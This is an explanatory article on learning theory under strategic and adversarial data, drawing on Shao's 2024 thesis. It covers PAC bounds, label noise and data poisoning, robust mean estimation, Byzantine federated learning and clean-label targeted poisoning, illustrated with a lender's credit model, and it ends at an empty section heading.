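# Trustworthy machine learning under social and adversarial data sources

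## What learning theory assumes about data, and who can break the assumption

Machine learning finds a prediction rule from examples instead of having a person write it by hand. Most of its theory assumes that the examples come from a fixed source and that nobody behind that source has a stake in what the learner concludes. In many uses, the people who supply or control the data do have a stake. Spammers write some of the mail used to train spam filters, loan applicants supply the facts a bank uses to score them, and hospitals decide how many of their records to contribute to a shared model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning under Social and Adversarial Data Sources*, Shao's 2024 doctoral thesis at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, groups such cases as social and adversarial data sources. Adversarial sources are opponents who want the learner to fail, while social sources are people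 and organisations who change the data as they pursue their own goals.

### A lender with honest data

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. For each past borrower, the lender has a list x of, say, ten numbers called features (income, existing debt, years in the current job and so on) and a label y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise. The lender must pick a rule h that gives a prediction h(x) for any x. The set of rules it can pick from is the hypothesis class H. For example, H could be the set of linear rules, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results, and approve applicants whose total reaches a threshold.

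The standard assumption is that one probability distribution D over pairs (x, y) produces everybody. Each past borrower is an independent draw from D, and so is each future applicant. The usual abbreviation is i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". (A real lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, which strains the assumption before anyone has tried to cheat.) If it holds, one number measures how good a rule is, its population risk:

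L_D(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from D.

The lender does not know D, so it cannot compute this, but it can count the errors a rule makes on the m past borrowers. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the rule in H that makes the fewest errors on those borrowers.

The usual test of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The lender chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A learner passes if some finite number of examples, the same for every D, is enough for it to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose population risk is within ε of the best in H. In the realizable setting, some rule in H makes no errors, so the learner's rule must have a risk of at most ε. The agnostic setting doesn't assume that H contains such an error-free rule.

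For a finite class in the realizable setting the proof that ERM passes takes a few lines, and it shows exactly where the assumption does its work. Call a rule bad if its population risk exceeds ε. A single past borrower fails to expose a given bad rule with probability below 1 − ε. The borrowers are independent, so all m of them fail to expose it with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets through without an error is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

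m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,024 rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 993 borrowers.

The multiplication is valid because the records are independent. An opponent who writes some of the m records breaks that step, because those records may fail to expose a bad rule or may make the one correct rule look wrong. The lender also assumes that future applicants will come from D when it takes a low risk under D to mean few errors on them. If people alter their features after the lender publishes the rule, they no longer come from D, so the proof is still valid but its conclusion is useless to the lender.

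There are infinitely many linear scores, so ln|H| is no help with them. The quantity that takes its place is the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis: the largest number d of points that the class can label in every possible way. With two features, a straight line can split three well-placed applicants in all eight ways, but no four applicants in all sixteen, so d = 3. With ten features, d = 11. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and in the realizable setting the number of examples that the best learner needs is of order

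(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the lender, with ε and δ as before, this comes to (11 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 1,400, times an unspecified constant. A lower bound from 1989, which has an explicit constant, shows that no learner can guarantee this accuracy with fewer than ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples, or 297 here.

Whether the formula has the right order was an open problem for decades, until *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Hanneke's learner trains many ERM rules on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Plain ERM can do worse, since for some classes it needs d·ln(1/ε) where the formula has d (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*). That would raise the lender's 1,400 to roughly 5,400. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proved that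 bagging, a heuristic from 1996 that trains on random resamples of the data and lets the results vote, also reaches the optimum.

Repayment is hardly realizable, because people lose jobs and two applicants with identical features can have different outcomes. In the agnostic setting the denominator becomes ε², which raises the lender's sample size from 1,400 to about 140,000, again times a constant, and plain ERM is already optimal. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, studied an intermediate case, where the features determine the label but no rule in H gets every label right. If any two rules in H disagree on at most K points, the number of examples needed grows only as K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring d and logarithmic factors. Two linear scores can disagree on infinitely many points, so this result doesn't help the lender,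 whose sample size still grows as 1/ε².

### Learning without a distribution

Online learning does not assume that data come from a distribution D, and it has no separate training set. Applicants arrive one at a time. The lender makes a prediction for each, learns the true outcome, and may revise the rule before the next applicant. The learner is judged by its mistake bound, the most errors it can make on any sequence. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, stressed that an adversary may choose both the examples and their order.

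The Halving algorithm makes few mistakes when the class of rules is finite. The lender keeps a list of all rules that have been right about every applicant so far and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. Each mistake means at least half of the rules on the list were wrong, and the lender removes them. A list of 1,024 rules can be halved only ten times before one rule is left, so the lender makes at most log2(1,024) = 10 mistakes, however many applicants there are. The bound doesn't limit when those mistakes happen, so an adversary can present the same easy applicant for a year before presenting the hard ones.

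Infinite classes can't always be learned online, even when they are easy to PAC learn. Suppose the rules are income cut-offs, with any real number allowed as the cut-off. The VC dimension is 1, so this class is among the easiest to PAC learn. But an adversary can indefinitely repeat the same move, presenting an income halfway between those of the highest-earning known defaulter and the lowest-earning known repayer, then declaring the lender's prediction wrong. Online learnability depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is at least as large as the VC dimension and is infinite here.

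Online learning allows for data that arrives in a hostile order, but not for every kind of hostile data. Halving still requires that some rule in the class be right about everyone and that every label be true, because a single false label can permanently eliminate the right rule. It also assumes that the features on the form are the ones that determine repayment. An applicant who alters the form to look more creditworthy violates that assumption without changing any label.

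### Moves and replies

Game theory can model people who react as players in a Stackelberg game, where one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. For example, a lender commits by publishing a credit score cut-off of 620, and applicants then respond.

A best response is the action that serves a player best, given what the others do. Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 620, a loan is worth $500 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $20 to obtain. An applicant at 605 spends $300 on 15 points and gets the loan. An applicant at 590 would have to spend $600, which is more than the loan is worth, and so does nothing. A lender who can predict these responses will take them into account when choosing the cut-off. A lender who does not know what applicants can afford to change cannot predict them, so Shao has the lender play the game repeatedly, posting a new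 rule for each applicant and learning from the outcome.

Some interactions have no leader. For example, three banks that pool records to train a joint model may each decide privately how many to contribute. Their choices form an equilibrium if no bank can gain by changing only its own contribution. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the group. All three banks may contribute very little because none would gain by being the only one to contribute more.

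### Four questions about whoever shapes the data

Security researchers already classify attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data, uses these three categories, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur. The scheme is sound, but its list of goals is too short for this subject. In slides on the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev names four: making the system unavailable, causing incorrect output, extracting private information, and getting round restrictions on use. The applicant who buys 15 points has none of these goals and would be happy for the lender to assess everyone else correctly.

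A person who supplies data may want at least three things: to make the learner err, to get a favourable decision, or to get a good model at little cost. The mathematics depends on which, because an opponent will change the data wherever that does most damage, whereas an applicant will change it only to gain approval. A guarantee against the worst possible change to a form therefore also protects the lender from ordinary applicants, provided they can't make larger changes than it covers. The drawback is that the lender must treat every applicant as a saboteur.

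How the i.i.d. assumption fails depends on when people manipulate the data. Manipulation before training corrupts the sample, while manipulation after training makes future data differ from the sample. The distinction blurs when a lender retrains its model, because the doctored loan applications it received become part of its training data.

*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) shows that PAC learning is impossible if a deployed model can shift the data arbitrarily. Any positive result therefore has to assume some limit on how the data can change, whether that is a maximum share of false records, a maximum distance in feature space, a price per point, or a known form for the shift.

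What the people supplying the data know can matter as much as what they can change. According to the survey, some attacks on training data work as expected only if the attacker knows the test examples. Applicants may know the whole decision rule, or only which of their neighbours were accepted or refused.

Put to the people around one lender, the four questions come out like this.

| Who | What they want | When they act | How much they can change | What they know |
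|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival who plants false repayment records | Errors of any kind | Before training | A share of the records | Perhaps the training method and some of the data |
| A fraud ring that adds true records chosen to get one bad loan approved | One particular error | Before training | A number of added records, all with correct labels | The target application and, ideally, the other data |
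| A fraudster who edits a doomed application until the rule passes it | An error on that application | After deployment | Small edits to one form | The rule, or the answers to repeated tries |
| An applicant who pays down a card just before applying | Approval | After deployment | Their own features, at a cost | The published rule |
| Borrowers who default because the model set them a high rate | Nothing from the model | After deployment | Their own repayment, and so the label | Perhaps only their own offer |
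| A small bank in a pooled project | A good model for few records | Before and during training | How many records it contributes | Its own data and the current joint model |
| A broker on commission who reports clients' prospects | Decisions that pay the broker | Before training | Their own reports | The clients, and how the lender uses reports |
| A borrowers' association whose members all fill in one field the same way | A better rule for members | Before the next retraining | Its members' records | The common plan |

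The borrowers who default under a high rate fit the scheme least well, since they are not trying to influence anything. They still belong in it because the model's predictions have changed the repayment rate it was supposed to predict. Performative prediction, a framework from 2020, describes such feedback with a distribution map from each deployed model to the data that result. Kirev and colleagues treat strategic applicants and attackers who alter inputs as special cases of it. This simplifies the notation but does not make the cases equally hard. Specifying the map still requires knowing what people want and what they are able to do.

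### How the strands came together

Researchers in separate fields studied these problems. Learning theorists came first. Michael Kearns and Ming Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which dates from 1988, the same year as Littlestone's paper, deals with training data in which an opponent controls a fraction of the examples. Computer security researchers came to the subject through spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that spammers could beat linear filters by inserting "good words" into their messages. The work on incentives is more recent and borrows from economics. Shao traces strategic classification, the study of people who change their features to get a favourable decision, to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues.

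Shao (2023) used the title phrase for a research abstract before the thesis appeared in July 2024. The part on social sources covers strategic individuals, data collectors who would rather contribute less, players learning in a game, and users with several objectives. The shorter adversarial part covers attackers who inject correctly labelled training examples and attackers who transform test inputs without changing the label, for instance by rotating a picture of a car.

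The thesis separates social from adversarial data sources by motive, which does not divide them cleanly. The attacker who rotates the car and the applicant who pays down a credit card for a week both change the features after the rule is in place, without changing the true label. The thesis puts them in different halves because the attacker wants the classifier to be wrong and the applicant wants a loan.

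## Learning when a fraction of the training data is false

The proof that ERM works for the lender does not hold if somebody else wrote some of the past borrowers' records. How much accuracy the lender loses depends on how many records are false, who picks them, and what that person can change. Learning theorists have a separate model for each case. In the classification models below, β is the share of false records, some rule in H classifies every honest record correctly, and the lender applies the finished rule only to honest applicants.

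### Who picks the false records

Random label noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced in 1988, has no opponent. Each label flips with probability β, independently of the others, and β is below one half. A rule with population risk r then disagrees with a label in two cases: the label is true and the rule is wrong, or the label is false and the rule is right. The total probability is

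(1 − β)r + β(1 − r) = β + (1 − 2β)r.

This rises with r, so the noise leaves the rules in the same order. With β at 5%, a perfect rule disagrees with 5% of the labels and a rule that is wrong about 10% of applicants disagrees with 14%. ERM can still find the better rule, but it needs more data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a sufficient sample size of 2·ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2β)²). For the lender's 1,024 rules, with ε and δ as before, this is about 262,000 borrowers, against 993 with clean labels. (The bound is a loose one, and Laird proved a smaller one.)

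In the malicious noise model, which Valiant proposed in 1985, an opponent has probability β of getting a chance to replace each arriving record with any features and any label. The opponent knows the true rule, the distribution and everything the learner has done so far, but can't choose which records it may replace.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) removes that last restriction. The opponent sees the whole sample before choosing which records to replace, and so can delete the honest records that the lender most needs. Diochnos reserves "noise" for cases where chance decides which records can be tampered with. By that definition, "nasty noise" is an older name for data poisoning.

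Statisticians have had their own model, Huber contamination, since the 1960s. Each data point comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − β and from another distribution N with probability β. The opponent chooses N without seeing the sample, and can add false points but not remove honest ones.

### Two rules that no amount of data can tell apart

Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that malicious noise sets a minimum error for any learner. Their proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Here is the argument for the lender, following Diochnos's version.

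Suppose there are only two kinds of applicant, salaried and freelance, and freelancers are a share ε of the total. Salaried applicants always repay. Either all freelancers repay or all of them default, and H contains a rule for each possibility. The opponent uses every chance to insert a freelancer with the wrong outcome. The lender's records are then made up of

- salaried borrowers who repaid, with probability (1 − β)(1 − ε);
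- freelancers with their true outcome, with probability (1 − β)ε;
- freelancers with a false outcome, with probability β.

If ε = β/(1 − β), true and false records of freelancers are equally common, and the data look the same whichever rule is right. With β at 5%, ε is 5.26%. The lender's data contain 90% salaried borrowers, 5% freelancers recorded as repaying and 5% freelancers recorded as defaulting, and a million more records would show the same proportions. Whether the lender approves or refuses freelancers, it will be wrong about 5.26% of applicants if the other rule is right.

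Plain ERM comes arbitrarily close to this floor. The true rule disagrees only with the false records, of which there are about βm, so the rule that ERM picks disagrees with at most that many records. Even if those are all honest records, its error rate on the (1 − β)m honest records is at most about β/(1 − β). The honest records are independent draws from D, so with enough of them the rule's error rate on future applicants will be close to its error rate on these records.

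Getting close to this limit takes many examples, however. *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* (Cesa-Bianchi et al., 1999) proved that a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension and Δ is the distance between the noise rate β and the largest rate that the target error ε allows, ε/(1 + ε). For the lender's linear scores (d = 11) and 5% malicious noise, reaching 6% error takes about 3,000 records and reaching 5.5% takes about 17,000, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

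The opponent is strong in this argument because it can invent freelancers. If it could only change labels, at the same random 5% of moments, at most about 5% of the freelancers' outcomes would be false, and the lender could rely on the majority outcome. Diochnos shows that ERM needs no more data against such an opponent than against random flips.

A nasty opponent can alter real records instead of inventing applicants. Suppose that 10% of applicants are freelancers. The opponent uses its 5% to reverse the outcome on half of the freelancers' records, and again the lender sees as many freelancers who repaid as defaulted. Any fixed decision about freelancers risks an error of 10%, and in general a fixed rule can't guarantee an error below 2β. ERM also achieves this bound, because its rule can be wrong about at most βm of the records in the sample and at most βm honest records that the opponent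 removed.

### Rules that toss a coin

Both floors assume that the rule always gives the same answer to the same applicant. If, under malicious noise, the lender instead tosses a coin for each freelancer, it misjudges half of them in either situation, or 2.63% of all applicants. Kearns and Li remarked that their results also hold for randomised rules, but this result holds for them only if the floor is halved. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, quotes their theorem with the halved constant.

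In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues got the error down to 6/7 of the old floor, but whether a learner could reach the lower floor from a sample of reasonable size remained an open question. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that it can, with an algorithm that needs on the order of d/ε² records and about 1/ε runs of ERM, where ε is now the excess over the lower floor. The final rule mixes majority votes, each taken among at most seven rules from H. The votes are essential because, as Blanc also proved, randomly choosing a single rule from H for each applicant can't reach the floor, even with unlimited data.

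Under nasty noise, the same algorithm reduces the error to 1.5β, and no learner that has to work for every D can do better. A lender that also has a clean set of application forms, without outcomes, can reduce the error to β. The forms show how common each kind of applicant is, which makes it harder for the opponent to hide what it added or removed.

Blanc had no efficient algorithm for that last case. Five months later, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) presented one in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*. For each candidate rule, they consider the share of records the opponent must have changed if that rule is true. They then look for a predictor whose error against every candidate is no larger than that candidate's share. The true rule's share is at most β, so the predictor's error is at most β plus a small excess, even though nobody knows which rule is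 true.

Their algorithm is efficient only if ERM is, and ERM is NP-hard for linear rules in the worst case. Klivans and colleagues have a second algorithm, for linear rules on Gaussian data, that avoids ERM. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent is of order 1/ε², or about 100 when the excess error ε is 0.1, so it is too slow for lenders to use any time soon.

Here are the lowest errors that any learner can guarantee when 5% of the records are false, however many records it has.

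| Type of corruption | Fixed rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious noise | 5.26% | 2.63% |
| Nasty noise, labels only | 10% | 5% |
| Nasty noise, whole records | 10% | 7.5%, or 5% with clean unlabelled data |

Blanc shows that a lender rarely needs to decide loans by coin toss, which it might reasonably refuse to do. Coin tosses matter only when identical applicants make up a noticeable share of the total, as the freelancers did. If no form is that common, the lender can toss the coin once for each possible form in advance and write down the results, which gives it a fixed rule with nearly the same error. With ten numerical features on each form, probably no form is that common.

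The table ignores computing time, and when computing time is limited, nasty noise can be far worse than malicious noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the learner must cope with every distribution, any efficient algorithm that tolerates malicious noise at rate β can be turned into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, with its error rising from τ to about τ(1 − β) + β. (A τ of 5.26% gives 10%, as in the table.) It also proves that if the distribution is fixed, an efficient algorithm can learn some classes accurately at one rate of malicious noise, but no efficient algorithm can learn them to even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The proof of this gap assumes that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does, and builds the classes out of cryptographic parts, so it gives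 no reason to expect such a gap for credit scores.

These results all measure error over the whole population of applicants. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) stresses that an opponent who uses all the allowed false data to target one chosen applicant poses a different problem.

### Estimating a mean

Many learning algorithms mostly compute averages repeatedly, and an average is easy to attack. If 95 honest points lie near 0 and 5 false ones lie at 1,000, the average is about 50, and the opponent can make it anything by moving one point far enough. The median lies between the 50th and 51st smallest points, which are both honest. These are at about the 53rd percentile of the honest points, so if the honest points follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the median is off by about 0.07, even if the false points are moved to a million.

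Now let every point have d coordinates (d is no longer the VC dimension). If we take the median of each coordinate separately, the error can grow with d, because a false point can affect every coordinate at once. If the opponent makes its five points large in all coordinates, each median is off by 0.07, and by Pythagoras the whole estimate is off by 0.07·√d, which is 0.7 with 100 coordinates and 7 with 10,000. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes the Tukey median, which takes into account every direction in space rather than just the d axes. Its error is of order β whatever d is, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

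Discarding points that lie too far out doesn't work either. With 10,000 coordinates, honest points lie about 100 from the true mean, give or take 0.7. Suppose the opponent generates points in the same way but adds 10 to each in the same hidden direction. These points lie about 100.5 from the true mean, which is within the normal range for honest points, yet they move the average by 0.5.

They do leave a trace in the variance. Along the hidden direction it is 5.75, where honest data would have 1. In general, a share β of points displaced by s moves the average by βs and adds about βs² to the variance, so an opponent who wants to shift the average by t has to add about t²/β to the variance in some direction. Two groups used this idea in 2016 to find the first efficient estimators whose error doesn't grow like √d. The version that people mostly use is the spectral filter:

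1. Give every point a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the weighted covariance matrix, then find the direction v in which the variance is largest (the matrix's top eigenvector).
3. If the variance along v is close to what honest data would have, stop and return the weighted mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the weighted mean, measured along v only.
5. Take the highest-scoring points, up to a total weight of twice the corruption budget. Multiply each one's weight by 1 minus its score divided by the top score.
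6. Go back to step 2.

Step 5 follows *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), which applies it to a related testing problem. Each pass removes the top-scoring point, so the loop must end. It may remove some honest points, but it removes more false ones. In the example, the false points make up 5% of the data but account for 79% of the total score.

If the honest points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and there are enough of them for the number of coordinates, the filter's error is at most a constant times σ√β. When β is 5%, this is a constant times 0.22σ, whether the data has ten coordinates or ten thousand. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that no method can achieve a smaller order of error without further assumptions, because two distributions that differ only in a share β of their mass, far out in the tails, can have means about σ√β apart. For Gaussian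 data with a known covariance, the error falls to order β√ln(1/β).

The filter as written requires the normal amount of variance as an input. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, analyse four reweighting methods, three of which need only a bound on the share of false points. Each step requires one top-eigenvector computation. Their guarantee requires that the method be allowed to remove less than one third of the weight, and the same threshold appeared in their numerical experiments with all four methods. Earlier work had found that when this share is one third or more, such methods can get stuck at weights arbitrarily far from the best ones. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) adapts filtering to means in which only a few coordinates matter.

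### When most of the data are bad

When at least half the points are false, no method can return a single reliable answer. For example, if only 20% are genuine, an opponent can arrange the other 80% into four clusters that look exactly like the genuine one but have different centres, so five answers fit the data equally well.

List-decodable learning produces a short list of answers, at least one of which is good. Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant gave efficient algorithms for it in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). If a share α of the points is genuine, the list needs on the order of 1/α entries, and the best entry can be within about σ/√α of the true mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the genuine data. When α is 20%, that distance is about 2.2σ, a weaker guarantee than the filter's.

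A few trusted points can then pick the right entry. Suppose the list has five candidate means, each at least 20 standard deviations from the others, and the right one is off by at most 5. To compare two candidates, the learner projects the trusted points onto the line that joins them and picks the candidate nearer to their average. With four trusted points, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a wrong choice to 1%, or 4% across all four comparisons that the right candidate has to win. In 10,000 dimensions, averaging the four trusted points directly would give an estimate about 50 standard deviations from the truth, so the accuracy comes mostly from the untrusted data used to build the list.

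### Data from several sources

So far, any record could be false, regardless of its source. A lender that buys records from several brokers can also use the source of each record, since if some of a broker's records are false, its others probably are too. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use this by comparing each source with a small trusted reference set. They measure how far a source is from the reference set by the discrepancy, which is the largest difference, over all rules in H, between a rule's error on the source and its error on the reference set. A source can differ from the reference set in many ways and still have a low discrepancy, provided the differences don't affect the rules' errors.

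Each source i, with m_i records and discrepancy d_i, then gets a weight α_i. The weights sum to 1 and minimise

Σ α_i·d_i + λ·√(Σ α_i²/m_i).

The first term gives more weight to sources that resemble the reference set. The second spreads the weight over many records, which reduces random error. A large λ amounts to pooling all the data, while λ = 0 puts all the weight on the closest source. The learner sets λ by cross-validation on the trusted data and then runs ERM with the weighted records.

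Konstantinov and Lampert tried this on reviews of 957 Amazon products, predicting whether each review was positive. For each product they had 100 trusted reviews and 100 reviews of every other product. Their method had an average error of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for pooling all the reviews. The gain is small, and simply standardising each source's features before pooling reduced the pooling error to 29.8%.

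The method did better when they damaged the data on purpose. They split animal photographs into a reference set and 59 sources of 500 images each, then corrupted some sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the method clearly beat pooling in 468 of 510 comparisons and the reference set alone in 442. It did not clearly lose any of them. With only 10 corrupted, it clearly beat pooling in 115 and tied in the rest.

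None of the six corruptions was designed to evade the method. The theory still offers some protection against an opponent, because a source with a low true discrepancy can't do much harm. But the learner has to estimate the discrepancy from a small reference set, and an opponent who has seen that set could tailor data to make the estimate low. Konstantinov and Lampert also let sources compute their own discrepancies to protect privacy, and suggest secure hardware to ensure the computation is correct.

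### Dishonest participants in joint training

Banks that train a model together often share gradients instead of records. A gradient describes how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on one bank's data. A central server averages the gradients, adjusts the model and sends it back for the next round. A dishonest bank can send anything, and if the server takes a plain average, that one bank can set the result to any value. Computer scientists call such participants Byzantine, after a 1982 puzzle about generals who have to agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

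Each gradient is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters, so combining the gradients is again a mean estimation problem. In 2017, Peva Blanchard and colleagues had the server use the one gradient closest to most of the others. In 2018, Dong Yin and colleagues replaced the average with coordinate-wise medians or trimmed means. These methods typically need more than half of the participants to be honest.

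They also have an error floor when honest participants differ. Suppose there are twenty banks, at most one of them dishonest, and each sends a single number. Nineteen send 0 and one sends 1. If the bank that sent 1 is lying, the honest average is 0. If it is honest and has unusual customers, the liar may be among the other nineteen, sending 0 to blend in, and the honest average is then 1/19, or about 0.053. The server gets the same twenty numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is off by at least 0.026 in one of them. In general, the floor is of order σ√β, as it was for the filter, but σ is now the spread between honest participants. Near the best model, the true average gradient is smaller than this error, so training can't make reliable progress.

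If the banks have the same kind of customers, their gradients differ only by chance, and the spread shrinks as each bank uses more records. If their customers differ, some of the spread remains however many records they use. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant studied a similar case in 2018, estimating a distribution over a finite set of outcomes from batches of k records each, when a share β of the batches is false. The best possible error is of order β/√k, plus a term for any real differences between honest batches, which doesn't shrink as the batches grow. If 5% of the batches are false and each has 100 records, the first term is around 0.005.

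Robust aggregation can therefore reduce accuracy when every source is honest. In the Amazon experiment, nobody had tampered with the reviews, and the sources differed only because people write differently about novels and USB drives. Konstantinov and Lampert also tested three median-based methods on these reviews, which combined separately trained models or their predictions rather than gradients. The three methods had errors between 32.5% and 32.9%, worse than the 31.2% from pooling all the reviews with no protection.

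## Poisoning aimed at a single prediction

The error floors for corrupted data are averages over all applicants, so a rule that errs on 1% of applicants counts as good no matter who they are. Someone who wants one bad loan approved only needs that application to be among the 1%. If they can control which applicants the rule gets wrong, they can get any single loan approved without changing the average error rate.

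Ali Shafahi and colleagues showed in 2018 that poisoning aimed at a single prediction works on neural networks. They knew the model and the picture they wanted it to misclassify, and they added correctly labelled pictures to the training data. The retrained network usually got that picture wrong, while its overall error hardly changed.

### What the attacker knows

In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker knows the training data and the test point x, and changes the data so that the learner errs on x. The learner doesn't know which point is the target. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, set out the definitions formally. If S′ stands for any training set that the attacker could produce within the budget, the two kinds of risk are

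untargeted: the largest value, over all S′, of the probability that the rule learned from S′ is wrong about a random x;

targeted: the probability that a random x is one for which some S′ makes the learned rule wrong.

A targeted attacker can prepare a different corrupted training set for each applicant, while an untargeted attacker must choose one, and the resulting rule applies to everyone. The targeted risk is therefore never smaller than the untargeted risk, and it can be much larger.

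A clean-label attacker may only add examples, and every added label must be true. The fraud ring that adds true records to get one bad loan approved is a clean-label attacker. If the attacker can add any number of examples, the targeted risk is called the attackable rate. The definition requires the realizable setting, because a "correct" label is hard to define when no rule in H is right about everyone.

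A clean-label attacker can't raise the average error of ERM much. Whatever correctly labeled examples the attacker adds, ERM still picks a rule that makes no errors on the m honest examples, so the usual bound on that rule's population risk holds.

### Two learners that fit the same data

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) uses intervals to show how much a learner's robustness to poisoning depends on which of several perfectly fitting rules it picks. In lending terms, suppose each applicant has a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each rule approves the applicants inside some interval. Nobody repays the loan, so the right interval is empty. The lender has records of 99 past borrowers, who all defaulted.

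One ERM learner returns the smallest interval that contains all the repayers, or the empty interval if there are none. Here there are none, so it correctly refuses everyone. Another ERM learner returns the longest interval that contains no defaulter, which here is the widest gap between neighbouring records. That gap covers about 5% of the range on average, so this learner wrongly approves about 5% of applicants.

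Now the ring wants a loan for an applicant at 0.42, and the nearest past borrowers are at 0.415 and 0.425. It adds true records of defaulters to all the other gaps until each is narrower than 0.01, which takes fewer than 100 records. The applicant's gap is then the widest, and the second learner approves the loan. The same attack works at every position that isn't already in the data, so the attackable rate is 100%. Yet the rule is wrong for only 1% of applicants, fewer than before the attack.

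The first learner resists because true records can only extend its interval towards the correct one. If the repayers actually lie between 0.3 and 0.6, its interval falls short by about 0.01 at each end, and the only attackable applicants are the roughly 2% it already misclassifies. In general, its attackable rate is of order 1/m, up to logarithms.

This extends to any class of rules where the overlap of two rules' approved regions is also the approved region of a rule in the class. Rules that set a permitted range for every feature are an example. The learner approves an applicant only if every rule that fits the data would. (21d + 16·ln(3/δ))/ε records are enough, where d is again the VC dimension. With ten features, d is 20, so about 49,000 records are enough for an attackable rate of 1%.

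Blum and colleagues also proved that if a deterministic learner's attackable rate tends to zero as the number of training examples m grows, its ordinary error must fall at least as fast as 1/m. The error of plain ERM can fall more slowly by a logarithmic factor, and in those cases its attackable rate does not tend to zero.

### Linear rules

For linear rules with two or more features, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate, however many records it has. The proof is easiest to picture with three features.

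Suppose applicants are points on a sphere of radius 1. The true rule cuts the sphere with a plane at distance 1/2 from the centre and approves the smaller cap, including its edge. All honest applicants lie on that edge, a circle, so they all repay. To attack an applicant at x, the ring draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at x. It then adds as many random defaulters from the second circle as there are honest records. Their labels are true, because the second circle lies outside the approved cap except at x.

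The lender sees two circles of data that touch at x, one of repayers and one of defaulters. Either circle could be the honest data, with the other planted by an attacker. The applicant at x repays if the first circle is honest and defaults if the second is, so the lender can only guess whether the applicant will repay.

Real applicants don't all sit on the boundary, so Blum and colleagues also study data with a margin γ, where all points fit inside a ball of radius 1 and no honest point lies within γ/2 of the boundary. A crude learner works here by covering the space with balls of radius γ/2 and giving each applicant the label of any past borrower in the same ball. Since the covering may need (2/γ)^n balls for n features, the required sample size grows exponentially with n. With γ = 1/8 and the lender's usual ε and δ, the bound is about 220,000 records for two features and about 3 × 10^15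 for ten.

Some exponential growth is unavoidable, although the proven minimum is far lower. For γ = 1/8 and more than 256 features, every learner needs at least about e^((n−1)/128)/(192ε) records in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, that is 1,300 records for 1,000 features and 5 × 10^16 for 5,000. The theorem doesn't cover the lender's ten features, so the number of records the lender needs remains very uncertain.

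Support vector machines (SVMs) choose the linear boundary with the widest margin on both sides. They are optimal PAC learners for linear rules, but one added record can make them misclassify a target. In the proof, honest repayers are spread over half of a high-dimensional sphere. Random directions there are nearly perpendicular, so no honest repayer is close to the target. The ring adds one true defaulter just across the boundary from the target, nearer to it than any repayer, and the SVM classifies the target as a defaulter. Even with γ = 1/8, an SVM needs about e^(n/128)/(768ε) records to keep the attackable rate below ε.

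### A limited number of poisoned records

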